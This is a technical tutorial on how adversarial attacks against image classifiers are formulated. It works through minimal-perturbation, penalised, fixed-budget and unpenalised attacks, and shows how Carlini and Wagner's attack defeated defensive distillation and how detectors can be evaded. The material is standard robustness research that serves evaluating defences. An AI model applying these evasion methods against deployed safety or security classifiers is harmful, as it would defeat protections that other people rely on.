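# How adversarial attacks are formulated, and what each formulation reveals about a defence

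## What an adversarial attack optimises

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The best-known cases are images. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) altered photographs so slightly that a person can hardly see the changes, and the image classifier AlexNet labelled every altered picture they displayed an ostrich. The idea is older than deep networks, and in *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) trace it to 2004, when researchers got spam past linear filters by changing a few words.

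Finding such an input is an optimisation problem. An attack program starts from a real input, computes how the model's output responds to small changes in it, and adjusts the input accordingly, often over hundreds of steps. The program needs an objective to minimise or maximise, and the two communities that studied the subject chose different ones. Szegedy and colleagues wanted to understand how neural networks represent images, so they looked for the smallest change that flips the label. Biggio and Roli worked on spam and malware detection, and supposed that an attacker who can alter a file by a certain amount will use all of it to get the file past the detector with as much confidence as possible.

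Both versions of the problem are still in use, along with two related formulations. For an ordinary classifier, they in principle give exactly the same measure of the model's robustness. But they produce different inputs, which matters when a defence does more than output a label.

### Scores, boundaries and sizes

A classifier takes an input $x$, which is a list of numbers such as pixel brightnesses, and picks one of several classes. A neural network does this by computing a raw score for each class, called a logit, and choosing the class with the highest logit. A function called softmax usually then turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1, so that people can read them as probabilities. Softmax keeps the order of the scores, so it does not change which class is chosen.

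Write $f_i(x)$ for the logit of class $i$ and $y$ for the right class. The quantity to watch is the right class's lead over its closest rival:

$$g(x) = f_y(x) - \max_{i \neq y} f_i(x)$$

The classifier is right when $g$ is positive and wrong when $g$ is negative. The points where $g = 0$ make up the decision boundary. A tie counts as an error here, as in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2023). Some attacks continue until $g$ has fallen to $-\kappa$, so that the wrong class beats the right one by at least $\kappa$, a confidence margin that the attacker picks.

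The change is a vector $\delta$ added to the input $x$, and a norm measures its size. Take $\delta = (-1.2, -1.6)$. Its L0 norm is 2, because two coordinates changed (L0 is not strictly a norm, but it is usually called one). Its L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, 2.8. Its L2 norm is the Euclidean length, 2, and its L∞ norm is the largest absolute change, 1.6. For images, a small L0 norm means that few pixels changed, perhaps drastically, while a small L∞ norm lets every pixel change a little. These norms are imperfect measures of what a person would notice, as Carlini and Wagner (2016) acknowledge in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* before using three of them.

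### The threat model

A claim that a model is robust makes no sense without a threat model, a description of the attacker that Biggio and Roli divide into goal, knowledge and capability.

An untargeted attack aims for any wrong label, while a targeted attack aims for a particular one. The two are equivalent when there are only two classes. (Biggio and Roli prefer "error-generic" and "error-specific", since "targeted" can also mean an attack on a particular user.) An attacker can build an untargeted attack by running a targeted attack towards each wrong class and keeping the result closest to the original input. Carlini and Wagner regard a direct untargeted attack as a faster but often less accurate way to do this.

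Researchers testing a defence usually assume white-box access, meaning that the attacker has the architecture and all the parameters and can therefore compute gradients. An attacker with less access can train a substitute model on similar data and attack that instead, hoping that the resulting example also fools the real target. An example that fools a model other than the one it was made for is said to transfer.

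An attacker's capability is the set of alterations they can make. Someone disguising malware can insert instructions that never run but can't remove the ones that do the damage. For images, researchers mostly reduce capability to a single number, the perturbation budget ε, which is the largest change the attacker may make, measured in the chosen norm. Separately, the result must be a valid input, for instance with every pixel between 0 and 1. A model's robust accuracy at a given budget is the share of test inputs it still classifies correctly under attack, and plotting that share against ε gives a robustness curve.

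### Four ways to write the problem

An attacker wants to make the model as wrong as possible while changing the input as little as possible. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) formulates this as a problem with two objectives and notes that they conflict, because a more confident error generally takes a larger change. An optimiser needs a single objective, and the formulations differ in how they handle the other one. Below, $X$ is the set of valid inputs.

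A minimal-perturbation attack makes size the objective and error the condition:

$$\min_{\delta} \|\delta\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad g(x+\delta) \le 0, \;\; x+\delta \in X$$

Szegedy and colleagues posed a targeted version of this problem. The problem is awkward to solve because the condition involves the network itself, and the set of inputs that a network gets wrong can have any shape.

So they solved something else. A penalised attack adds the two quantities together with a weight $c$:

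$$\min_{\delta} \|\delta\|^2 + c \cdot \max(g(x+\delta), -\kappa) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x+\delta \in X$$

Here the second term falls as the model's error grows, and stops falling once the error reaches the margin κ. This is one of several versions. Szegedy and colleagues used a different loss and applied $c$ to the size of the change, so a large $c$ in their paper has the effect of a small one here. They noted that the method would find the smallest change exactly if the loss were convex (bowl-shaped, so that any local minimum is also the global one), but that it is an approximation for neural networks. Liang and colleagues add that a penalty method may return an input that fails the original condition because the model still gets it right. The attacker therefore needs to search for a suitable $c$.

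A fixed-budget attack swaps the roles. Error becomes the objective and size the condition:

$$\min_{\delta} g(x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon, \;\; x+\delta \in X$$

Many papers write this as maximising a loss, which is equivalent with the sign reversed. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) explains that swapping the objective and the constraint simplifies the problem, because the constraint is now convex, a ball around the original input, and the complicated function is in the objective, where gradient methods can handle it. In projected gradient descent, the optimiser takes a step and, if the step leaves the ball, moves the point back to the nearest point inside. Since the objective doesn't reward small changes, such attacks tend to use the whole budget. *Alternating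 Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) says that their results typically lie on the outer surface of the permitted region.

The names for fixed-budget attacks can be confusing. Biggio and Roli call them "maximum-confidence", referring to confidence in the wrong class, while *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* calls the same family "minimum-confidence", referring to confidence in the right class.

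An unpenalised attack leaves size out altogether:

$$\min_{\delta} g(x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x+\delta \in X$$

Deleting the size term from the penalised objective but keeping a hard limit on $\|\delta\|$ gives a fixed-budget attack. An attack is unpenalised only if the limit is removed too, leaving only the requirement that the perturbed input be valid. This requirement defines the same region for every starting input, whereas a budget defines a ball around each one. If the budget is so large that the ball contains every valid input, the budget has no effect and the fixed-budget attack becomes unpenalised. For pixels between 0 and 1, this happens at an L∞ budget of 1.

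Whether the output of an unpenalised attack counts as an adversarial example depends partly on the definition. Carlini and Wagner require the altered input to resemble the original, so they exclude hidden voice commands, which are sounds that a speech recogniser transcribes as words but a person doesn't hear as speech. In ordinary robustness testing, Cinà and colleagues record each attack's success rate with no limit on the size of the change, but only to check that the attack works at all. An attack that can't fool an image classifier even when it may replace the whole image is faulty. One implementation in their benchmark had a success rate of only 38% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes.

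### One example through all four

A classifier small enough to solve by hand shows what each of these does. It has two classes and two input coordinates, and the right class's lead is

$$g(x) = 3x_1 + 4x_2 - 1$$

The input is $(1, 2)$, where $g = 3 + 8 - 1 = 10$, so the classifier is right. The boundary is the line $3x_1 + 4x_2 = 1$. We measure size by L2 length.

A change $\delta$ moves the score to $10 + 3\delta_1 + 4\delta_2$. The vector $(3, 4)$ has length 5, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality a change of length $t$ can lower the score by at most $5t$, to $10 - 5t$. It reaches that minimum only when it points in the direction $(-0.6, -0.8)$, straight at the boundary.

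The minimal-perturbation attack uses the smallest $t$ for which $10 - 5t \le 0$, which is $t = 2$. It changes the input by $(-1.2, -1.6)$, moving it to $(-0.2, 0.4)$, which is on the boundary, where $g = 0$.

When the penalised attack moves a length $t$ in the best direction, its objective is $t^2 + c \cdot \max(10 - 5t, -\kappa)$. While the score is above $-\kappa$, the derivative is $2t - 5c$, which is zero at $t = 2.5c$. The attack therefore stops at length $2.5c$ or at the length where the score reaches $-\kappa$, whichever is shorter. With $\kappa = 0$ the second length is 2, and the attack reaches it only if $c$ is at least 0.8. At $c = 0.4$ it stops at length 1 with a score of 5, so the classifier is still right even though the optimiser has found the exact minimum of the objective. This is an example of the caveat of Liang and colleagues.

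When $\kappa = 5$, the score must fall to −5, which takes a change of length 3. The attack reaches this score for any $c$ of at least 1.2. For $c$ between 0.8 and 1.2, it causes an error but with less than the requested margin. At $c = 1$, for example, it stops at length 2.5 with a score of −2.5. Raising $c$ above 1.2 has no effect because the term in $g$ has reached its floor. Without the floor, the change would keep growing as $c$ increased, so $c$ would determine its size.

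With $\varepsilon = 3$, the fixed-budget attack moves the full distance allowed in the direction that lowers $g$ fastest. It ends at $(-0.8, -0.4)$ with $g = -5$, the same point that the penalised attack reaches with $\kappa = 5$. With $\varepsilon = 1.5$, it can only lower $g$ to 2.5, so the input is still classified correctly and the attack fails.

For the unpenalised attack, we assume that each coordinate must lie between −4 and 4, because the score of a linear classifier could otherwise decrease without limit. The lowest score is at the corner $(-4, -4)$, where $g = -12 - 16 - 1 = -29$. The change from $(1, 2)$ is $(-5, -6)$, which has length $\sqrt{61}$, about 7.8, and is not in the direction of steepest descent. Where the input ends up now depends on the shape of the valid range, and every starting point in the square leads to the same corner.

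| Attack | Setting | End point | Length of change | Score $g$ | Error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal-perturbation | none | (−0.2, 0.4) | 2 | 0 | yes, on the boundary |
| Penalised | κ = 0, c = 0.4 | (0.4, 1.2) | 1 | 5 | no |
| Penalised | κ = 0, c ≥ 0.8 | (−0.2, 0.4) | 2 | 0 | yes, on the boundary |
| Penalised | κ = 5, c ≥ 1.2 | (−0.8, −0.4) | 3 | −5 | yes |
| Fixed-budget | ε = 1.5 | (0.1, 0.8) | 1.5 | 2.5 | no |
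| Fixed-budget | ε = 3 | (−0.8, −0.4) | 3 | −5 | yes |
| Unpenalised | coordinates in [−4, 4] | (−4, −4) | about 7.8 | −29 | yes |

Although κ = 5 and ε = 3 lead to the same point here, they aren't interchangeable, because the margin κ is in units of the score and the budget ε is in units of the input. Multiplying $g$ by 10 changes neither the labels nor the distance of 2 to the boundary, but a margin of 5 then takes a change of length 2.1 instead of 3. The same κ may therefore produce very confident errors on one network and marginal ones on another, so a reported κ is hard to interpret without the scale of the logits.

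The smallest change that causes an error also depends on the norm. In L∞ it lowers both coordinates by 10/7, about 1.43. In L1 it lowers only the second coordinate, by 2.5, because that coordinate has the larger weight. In L0 changing one coordinate is enough. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) gives the general rule behind the L1, L2 and L∞ figures, which is that no change smaller than $g(x)$ divided by a Lipschitz constant can cause an error. The Lipschitz constant is the fastest rate at which $g$ can vary per unit of change in the chosen norm. In the example, the L2 bound is 10/5 = 2, and it is exact because the slope is the same everywhere. A network's slope varies, so the bound usually falls short of the true distance. An attack gives an upper bound on that distance, because the nearest error is no further away than any error the attack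 finds, but may be nearer.

### Why perfect attacks agree

Exact solutions to the minimal-perturbation problem and the fixed-budget problem must give the same robust accuracy at every budget, provided the classifier labels every input instead of rejecting some.

For a test input $x$, let $d(x)$ be the length of the smallest change that causes an error, so $d(x) = 0$ if the classifier is already wrong on $x$. Let ε be any budget.

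If $d(x) \le \varepsilon$, the smallest error-causing change fits within the budget and gives $g \le 0$. A perfect fixed-budget attack finds a change with $g$ at least that low, so it also causes an error, and both attacks count $x$ as broken.

If $d(x) > \varepsilon$, no change within the budget causes an error, since $d(x)$ is defined as the length of the smallest change that does. Any fixed-budget attack therefore fails, and $x$ is counted as robust under both attacks.

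Since this holds for each input, it holds for the share of inputs. On a test set of $N$ inputs both attacks give

$$\text{robust accuracy at } \varepsilon = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{x} \mathbb{1}[d(x) > \varepsilon]$$

where the bracketed term is 1 if the inequality is true and 0 otherwise. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, define the ideal robustness curve by this formula. As an illustration, take three inputs to the linear classifier with scores 4, 10 and 15. Their distances are 0.8, 2 and 3, so robust accuracy is two thirds at a budget of 1, one third at 2.5, and zero at 3.

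The argument holds only if the fixed-budget attack optimises $g$, or something else whose sign separates right from wrong, and papers don't always meet this condition. The popular cross-entropy loss, which grows as the probability of the right class shrinks, doesn't meet it when there are more than two classes. Suppose an attack can reach only two altered inputs. At the first, the right class has probability 0.40 and the other two have 0.30 each, so the classifier is right. At the second, the right class has probability 0.45 and the other two have 0.55 and 0, so the classifier is wrong. Cross-entropy is higher at the first input, so a perfect maximiser picks that one and misses the error. An attack can fix this by checking every point it visits for an error, or by optimising the margin directly.

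Biggio and Roli call it a misconception that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed. One of their reasons is that minimal examples support only a guarantee against an average level of perturbation, whereas attacks at increasing budgets trace the whole curve of accuracy against budget. This is a fair criticism of papers that report only a mean distance, as many on minimal-perturbation attacks have, but it isn't a limit of the attack itself. If the distance for each input is kept, the curve can be computed at any budget, which *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) lists as an advantage of minimal-perturbation attacks. Cinà and colleagues do the reverse, obtaining a minimal distance from fixed-budget attacks by running them at a series of budgets and keeping the smallest budget that succeeds.

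The penalised and unpenalised attacks have no such guarantee. A reader who took the unpenalised row of the table as a distance would conclude that $(1, 2)$ is safe up to a budget of about 7.8, when it is actually safe only up to 2.

### Where the agreement ends

A network's $g$ has dips and plateaus, and a gradient method can stop in the wrong one. For a plain classifier, any resulting inaccuracy always makes the model look more robust than it is. A fixed-budget attack that misses an error counts the input as robust, and a minimal-perturbation attack that returns too long a change counts it as robust at every budget between the true minimum and the length returned. So if two such attacks disagree about a plain classifier, the lower robust accuracy is the better estimate, and the disagreement comes from the solvers.

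Attack results can differ greatly because of implementation details and default settings. Cinà and colleagues score each attack by how close its robustness curve comes to the best available curve, which they build from the smallest successful change that any attack in their benchmark found for each input. One fixed-budget attack, APGD, scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 under the L1 norm in its original code and 26% in a popular software library. The library version made five random starts instead of one and used up its allowed model evaluations before reaching the smaller perturbation budgets. They also found that many implementations return the last point of the search even when an earlier one was better. Liang and colleagues examined two solvers from AutoAttack, a standard collection of four attacks, with one solver for each formulation. They found that the default number of steps usually stopped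 both solvers before they reached their best result.

With strong solvers the gap nearly closes, as the argument implies. Scionis and colleagues compared AutoAttack, which reports robust accuracy at one budget at a time, with their own collection of minimal-perturbation attacks on 13 defended models that they had not used to assemble the collection. Under the L∞ norm, when the new collection had its largest allowance of model evaluations, the two scored within one percentage point of each other on every model, on a scale like that of Cinà and colleagues. Under L2 the largest gap was almost five points, in favour of the minimal-perturbation collection. The comparison of formulations is imperfect because one of AutoAttack's four members is itself a minimal-perturbation attack and AutoAttack's curve had to be interpolated between ten budgets. The result is what one would expect if search quality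 accounted for the remaining difference, but it can't prove that.

A detector breaks the agreement between the minimal-perturbation and fixed-budget attacks, and better search won't restore it. A detector tries to flag adversarial inputs so that the system can reject them, so an attack succeeds only if the input is misclassified and not flagged. Suppose the linear classifier has a detector that flags any input with a score strictly between −1 and 1, on the theory that barely decided cases are suspicious. The minimal-perturbation attack still returns the point with $g = 0$, which the detector flags, so anyone relying on that attack would record the input as safe at every budget. The fixed-budget attack with $\varepsilon = 3$ returns a point with $g = -5$, which evades the detector. Unflagged errors begin at a perturbation length of 2.2, where the score reaches −1.

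A different detector can reverse the advantage. If it flags all scores below −3 instead, it catches the fixed-budget attack at $\varepsilon = 3$ and misses the minimal one, so neither formulation is stronger in general. In both cases, the attack that was caught had searched for any error, while the test counted only unflagged errors. The proof above holds for any definition of success that both attacks share, so two perfect attacks that searched for unflagged errors would agree again. That search is harder, however. Bryniarski and colleagues point out that swapping the objective and the condition worked because it left only a convex condition, but that a detector adds a second complicated function, so one of the two always remains as a condition.

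Biggio and Roli describe a real example in the iCub humanoid robot's vision system, which recognises 28 kinds of object. The defence rejected images whose internal representation in the network lay far from those of the training images. It helped only against small changes, and it somewhat reduced accuracy on unaltered images. With larger changes, an image's representation became indistinguishable from that of the attacker's target class, even though the image still looked nothing like that class. A test that used only the smallest successful changes would have covered only the range in which the defence worked.

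The remaining case is transfer, in which the attacker optimises against one model but the system runs another. For example, the attacker might use the linear classifier above while the system runs one with score $3x_1 + 4x_2 + 2$, whose boundary is parallel to the first and 0.6 further from the input. The minimal-perturbation example, at $(-0.2, 0.4)$, scores 3 on the second classifier, which labels it correctly. The fixed-budget example, at $(-0.8, -0.4)$, scores −2, so both classifiers mislabel it. When an input sits exactly on one model's boundary, a small difference between models can make the attack fail. This is Biggio and Roli's main argument for maximum-confidence attacks, and Carlini and Wagner propose testing defences with high-confidence examples made on an undefended model.

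Some early transfer measurements loosely fit this picture. Szegedy and colleagues made adversarial versions of handwritten digits for several small networks and tested them on the others. Examples made for a lightly regularised linear classifier, with an average distortion of 0.062 per pixel, fooled two networks with hidden layers 2% and 3.9% of the time. Examples made for a heavily regularised linear classifier, with an average distortion of 0.14, fooled the same two networks 48.1% and 47% of the time. The source models differed as well as the distortions, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of a larger distortion. Size alone is not enough, since random noise with a distortion of 0.3 produced errors of only 5% and 4.3% on those networks. A larger change helps transfer when it goes further in a direction that the two models share.

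## The Carlini–Wagner attack on defensive distillation

In their penalised attack, Szegedy and colleagues minimised the cross-entropy towards a chosen wrong class plus $c$ times the size of the change. They ran the attack repeatedly, using a line search to pick $c$. Their optimiser was a variant of L-BFGS that keeps every pixel between 0 and 1; L-BFGS uses recent gradients to estimate how a function curves. They describe looking for the smallest $c$ that produces the wrong label, which seems to be a slip. Since $c$ multiplies the size of the change, the useful value is the largest one at which the attack still succeeds.

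The L-BFGS attack worked on every network it was first tested on. Two years later, defensive distillation stopped it and several faster attacks. Carlini and Wagner beat that defence by rebuilding the penalised attack one part at a time, and most of what people now mean by a penalised attack comes from their version.

### How defensive distillation hid the gradient

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, adapted a technique for compressing large networks into small ones. It relies on a softmax with a temperature $T$, which divides every logit before the probabilities are computed:

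$$F_i(x) = \frac{e^{f_i(x)/T}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)/T}}$$

A high temperature brings the probabilities closer together. The defender trains a first network at a high temperature, records its probabilities for every training image, and trains a second network of the same shape to reproduce them at the same temperature. The defender then sets $T$ back to 1 and deploys the second network. The recorded probabilities carry more information than plain labels, for example that a particular 7 looks a little like a 1. Papernot and colleagues expected training on them to produce a smoother classifier, whose output changes little when the input changes slightly.

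They tested defensive distillation with their own attack, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA). JSMA greedily picks pixels to alter until the network outputs a chosen wrong class or the attack reaches its limit on altered pixels. Distillation cut its success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. The gradients the attack relied on shrank by a factor of up to $10^{30}$. Papernot and McDaniel (2016) then tried the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign, in a follow-up, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*. At ε = 0.3, its success rate on MNIST fell from 88.03% to below 1.5%.

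Larger logits are a simpler explanation than smoothness, which is unlikely to account for a factor of $10^{30}$. During training at $T = 100$, the softmax divides the logits by 100, so the network learns to produce logits about 100 times larger, but the softmax no longer divides them when the network is in use. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) summed the absolute values of the logits and found a mean of 5.8 on an ordinary network and 482 on a distilled one.

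If there are two classes and the correct one's logit is ahead by 5, the wrong class has a probability of about 0.007. If the lead is 500, the probability is about $10^{-217}$, which is too small for 32-bit arithmetic to represent, so the computer stores it as 0. The derivative of a class's probability with respect to its own logit is $F_i(1 - F_i)$, which also becomes 0. An attack that works through the probabilities therefore gets a zero gradient and stops. But the decision boundary hasn't moved, because rescaling the logits doesn't change any label.

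Carlini and Wagner repaired JSMA by dividing the logits by $T$ before applying the softmax. With this and two smaller changes, the attack reached its target class on 96.4% of images against a distilled network, altering 36.4 pixels on average. Against an undistilled network, it succeeded on 86% of images and altered 45 pixels on average. They caution that they had tuned the attack for distilled networks, so the comparison doesn't show that distillation makes a network easier to attack.

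JSMA can also use the logits directly, but that version failed on distilled networks for a different reason. It weighs all logit changes equally, so it rejects a pixel that adds 10 to the target's logit if it also adds 15 to the logit of a class that has no chance of being predicted. Distillation magnifies these irrelevant differences. Dividing the logits by $T$ did not make the fast gradient sign method work, and Carlini and Wagner say they can't explain why.

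*Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) disputes that breaking distillation required a sophisticated attack. It reports that a simple targeted gradient-sign attack also succeeds, and attributes this to the targeting. The algebra partly supports this explanation. For a target class $q$, the derivative of $-\log F_q$ with respect to $f_q$ is $F_q - 1$, which is close to −1 when the target is very unlikely. For an untargeted attack that raises $-\log F_y$, the corresponding derivative is $F_y - 1$, which is practically 0 when the network is sure of the right class $y$. So a targeted cross-entropy attack still has a usable gradient, provided that the program computes it directly from the logits, without forming the rounded probabilities. But targeting alone can't be sufficient, because distillation stopped JSMA, which is also targeted.

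By 2017 the defence's inventors agreed that attackers could evade it. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2017) attributes the failure to gradient masking, in which a defence destroys the gradients that attacks follow without reducing the model's errors, and proposes a variant meant to address this.

### Rebuilding the penalised attack

Carlini and Wagner began by testing seven loss functions, each meant to be zero or less exactly when the network outputs the target class. They ran the penalised attack with each one, and the table gives their results for 1,000 MNIST instances with randomly chosen target classes.

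| Loss | Computed from | What it measures | Mean L2 size | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | probabilities | cross-entropy towards the target | 4.35 | 100% |
| 2 | probabilities | best rival's lead over the target, floored at 0 | 3.22 | 44% |
| 3 | probabilities | a smoothed version of loss 2 | 3.47 | 44% |
| 4 | probabilities | how far the target falls short of 0.5, floored at 0 | 4.03 | 55% |
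| 5 | probabilities | a logarithm of the target's probability | 3.58 | 100% |
| 6 | logits | best rival's lead over the target, floored at 0 | 3.47 | 100% |
| 7 | logits | a smoothed version of loss 6 | 3.53 | 100% |

The mean covers only successful attacks, so loss 2 looks good partly because its failures on hard images are excluded. Carlini and Wagner adopted loss 6.

Carlini and Wagner put the gap in quality between the best and worst losses at a factor of three, and name cross-entropy, the usual choice until then, as the worst. Their measurements only partly support this. Cross-entropy needed changes 18% to 34% larger than loss 6 did across all the settings they tried, but it never failed. The largest gaps were between loss 6 and losses 2, 3 and 4. When each attack could pick its easiest target class, for instance, loss 4 needed changes 2.6 times as large as loss 6 did and still failed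 14% of the time.

It is also unclear what loss 1 was, because the printed formula rises as the target becomes more likely, when it should fall. The formula for loss 5 takes the logarithm of a number that is never positive. The obvious correction gives $-\log(2F_q)$, which is cross-entropy plus a constant, and loss 5 did nearly as well as loss 6. The case against cross-entropy is therefore weaker than the paper suggests, at least on networks whose probabilities don't round to 0.

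The paper's explanation for the weak losses is convincing for loss 4. On a straight line from an image to its adversarial version, the target's logit rises almost linearly, so its probability follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at first and then steep. On the flat part, $c$ has to be very large for the loss to outweigh the penalty for changing the image, and the attack needed an average $c$ of about $10^6$ for loss 4. Once the curve steepens, the same $c$ makes the size penalty negligible, and the optimiser moves in whichever direction reduces the loss fastest. A logit loss has a similar slope along the whole line, so one value of $c$ can work throughout the search.

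They then replaced the floor of 0 in loss 6 with $-\kappa$, which gives the confidence margin. For a target class $q$ the attack solves

$$\min_{w} \; \|x' - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\Big(\max_{i \neq q} f_i(x') - f_q(x'),\; -\kappa\Big), \qquad x' = \tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh w + 1)$$

The attack now optimises over $w$ because the pixels have to stay between 0 and 1. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, any $w$ gives a valid image. The alternatives were to clip the image after every step, which can disrupt optimisers that use momentum, or to clip inside the objective, which can leave a pixel stuck beyond its limit, where the gradient is zero. With loss 6, the tanh version and clipping after every step gave nearly identical mean perturbation sizes, 3.47 and 3.41, while clipping inside the objective gave 4.11. The tanh version has the practical benefit of working with any optimiser. Carlini and Wagner used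 Adam, a gradient method that adapts its step for each coordinate, because it was the fastest of the three they tried.

The constant $c$ still has to be chosen. On MNIST, with loss 6 and values of $c$ from 0.01 to 100, the attack rarely succeeded when $c$ was below 0.1 and always succeeded when it was above 1, but the changes to the image grew. The attack therefore runs a modified binary search for the smallest $c$ that succeeds. In the comparison of losses, this took 20 rounds of 10,000 Adam steps each. The smallest successful $c$ doesn't always give the smallest change, but the change it gave was within 5% of the best found at any $c$ in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%.

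The attack can also restart from random points near the original image, in case the first search got stuck. Because stored images have 256 brightness levels, it rounds each pixel. If this undoes the attack, it alters one pixel at a time until the attack works again. Most earlier work had ignored rounding, which has little effect on large changes but can undo very small ones.

Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack runs their L2 attack repeatedly, each time freezing the pixel that contributed least. Their L∞ attack needed a different penalty because the gradient of the L∞ norm acts only on the most altered pixel. While the optimiser reduces the change to that pixel, the change to another grows, and the search oscillates. They instead penalised every pixel whose change exceeded a threshold, and lowered the threshold by 10% whenever all the changes fell below it.

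### What the attack found

Against distilled networks trained at $T = 100$, all three attacks succeeded on every image. The table gives the average change they needed with random target classes.

| Norm | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 (pixels) | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

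The two success rates, 100% here and about 0.5% in the original evaluation, aren't strictly comparable. JSMA had to stop after altering 112 pixels on MNIST, whereas Carlini and Wagner counted a success however large the change was. But in the L0 row, their attack needed to alter only 19 pixels on average, and 36 when it had to reach the most difficult class, so the difference hardly affects the conclusion.

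Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation adds almost no value. That is fair for MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 the L2 and L∞ changes were nearly twice as large on the distilled network. Either distillation made that network slightly more robust or it made the search harder. We can't tell which from an attack alone, since it only gives an upper bound on the smallest change that would fool the network. Raising the temperature didn't provide any protection. JSMA's success rate on MNIST had fallen from 91% at $T = 1$ to 24% at $T = 5$ and 0.5% at $T = 100$, but with the new L2 attack, the correlation between temperature and the mean size of the change was −0.05.

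Carlini and Wagner's attack broke defensive distillation because its loss still had a gradient, not because its formulation was penalised. The L-BFGS attack was penalised too, and it failed. Carlini and Wagner report that it works again if it uses their logit loss, or if it keeps cross-entropy and divides the logits by $T$. JSMA, which isn't a penalised attack, recovered with the same division.

Carlini and Wagner also broke defensive distillation without using the distilled network's gradients. They made adversarial digits on an ordinary network and passed them to a second network trained on the other half of the data. Transfer rose in proportion to κ and levelled off near 100% at about κ = 20. When the second network was distilled, transfer reached 100% only at κ = 40. Both values of κ are in the units of an ordinary network's logits, so distillation seems to have moved the boundary somewhat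 further from what the source network predicts, but not far enough to prevent transfer. Gradient masking doesn't help against an attack that never uses the defended network's gradients. Researchers later used the same high-confidence examples against detectors.

### Why the loss needs a floor

Without the floor in loss 6, the penalised objective could miss the smallest successful change even with a perfect optimiser.

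Suppose there are only three possible changes, and a change succeeds if its loss is at most 3.

| Candidate | Size | Loss | Size + c × loss | Size + c × max(loss − 3, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 | 4c | c |
| B | 1 | 3 | 1 + 3c | 1 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

B is the smallest change that succeeds. With the raw loss, B has a lower objective than A only if $1 + 3c < 4c$, which means $c > 1$, and a lower objective than C only if $1 + 3c < 2$, which means $c < 1/3$. No $c$ satisfies both conditions, so the attack never returns B, however finely it searches over $c$. It returns A, which fails, when $c$ is below 1/2, and C, which is twice as large as necessary, when $c$ is above 1/2. With the floored loss in the last column, the attack returns B for every $c$ above 1.

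The confidence margin changes the point at which the loss stops decreasing. If the attacker wants a loss of at most 0, which here corresponds to a margin of 3, minimising the objective should return C.

Szegedy and colleagues remarked that their penalty method would be exact for convex losses. They are right about the raw loss, because convexity rules out the gaps that a weighted sum skips over. If the loss in this example were convex, going a quarter of the way from A to C would give a change of size at most 0.5 with a loss of at most 3. That change would succeed and be smaller than B, so B could not be the smallest success.

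Penalised attacks can be justified even when the loss isn't convex. If the loss is floored at zero for successful changes, the global minimum of the objective is the smallest successful change for any network, provided $c$ is large enough. Let $s$ be the size of that change. Every smaller change fails, so it has a positive loss $h$. The successful change has the lower objective value if $c$ exceeds $(s - \text{size})/h$, where "size" is the size of the failed change. With 256 brightness levels per pixel there are only finitely many images, so one of these ratios is the largest, and any $c$ above it works. If pixels could vary continuously, the ratio might grow without limit where the loss is very flat just short of the boundary. The global minimum would then approach the smallest successful change as $c$ grew, without necessarily reaching it.

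Finding that minimum is a separate problem, and non-convexity does make it harder, as it does for every other formulation. The experiment on $c$ gives an idea of how much. Loss 6 has a floor, so the true minimum no longer depends on $c$ once $c$ is large enough. But the changes that Carlini and Wagner found kept growing as $c$ rose past 1, so that growth must come from the optimiser.

The linear classifier from the previous section shows how this happens. For a change of length $t$ in the best direction, the objective is $t^2 + c \cdot \max(10 - 5t, 0)$, which is smallest at $t = 2$ for any $c$ of at least 0.8. With a step size of 0.01 and $c = 1$, gradient descent raises $t$ from 0 to 2 and then keeps it within 0.04 of 2. With $c = 100$, the first step takes $t$ from 0 to 5. It then decreases gradually until it falls just below 2, and the next step takes it to almost 7. This does little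 harm in one dimension, because the search passes close to 2 on every return and the attack can keep the best point it has visited. In a network with thousands of inputs, a jump of that size can land near a different part of the boundary, and the search may never return.

So a large $c$ makes the objective correct and a small $c$ makes it easier to minimise, and the binary search looks for a compromise. It is less clear how much the floor matters in practice. Loss 7 has no floor and performed within 2% of loss 6, but it nearly has one, because it can fall by only $\log 2$, about 0.69, after the attack succeeds.

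### Adjusting the weight during the search

The binary search takes a lot of computation because each value of $c$ needs a complete run of the optimisation, and the right value differs between images and models by orders of magnitude. Augmented Lagrangian methods, which are much older than adversarial examples, estimate this weight during the optimisation.

Augmented Lagrangian methods add two terms to the objective. The first is a quadratic penalty $\frac{\rho}{2} h^2$, where $h$ is the amount by which the condition fails. In the linear example, $h = 10 - 5t$. With $\rho = 0.08$ the minimum is at $t = 1$, and with $\rho = 8$ it is at $t = 1.98$. It reaches 2 only as $\rho$ goes to infinity, and a huge $\rho$ causes the same trouble as a huge $c$. The second term is $\mu h$, and the methods raise the multiplier $\mu$ by $\rho h$ after each round.

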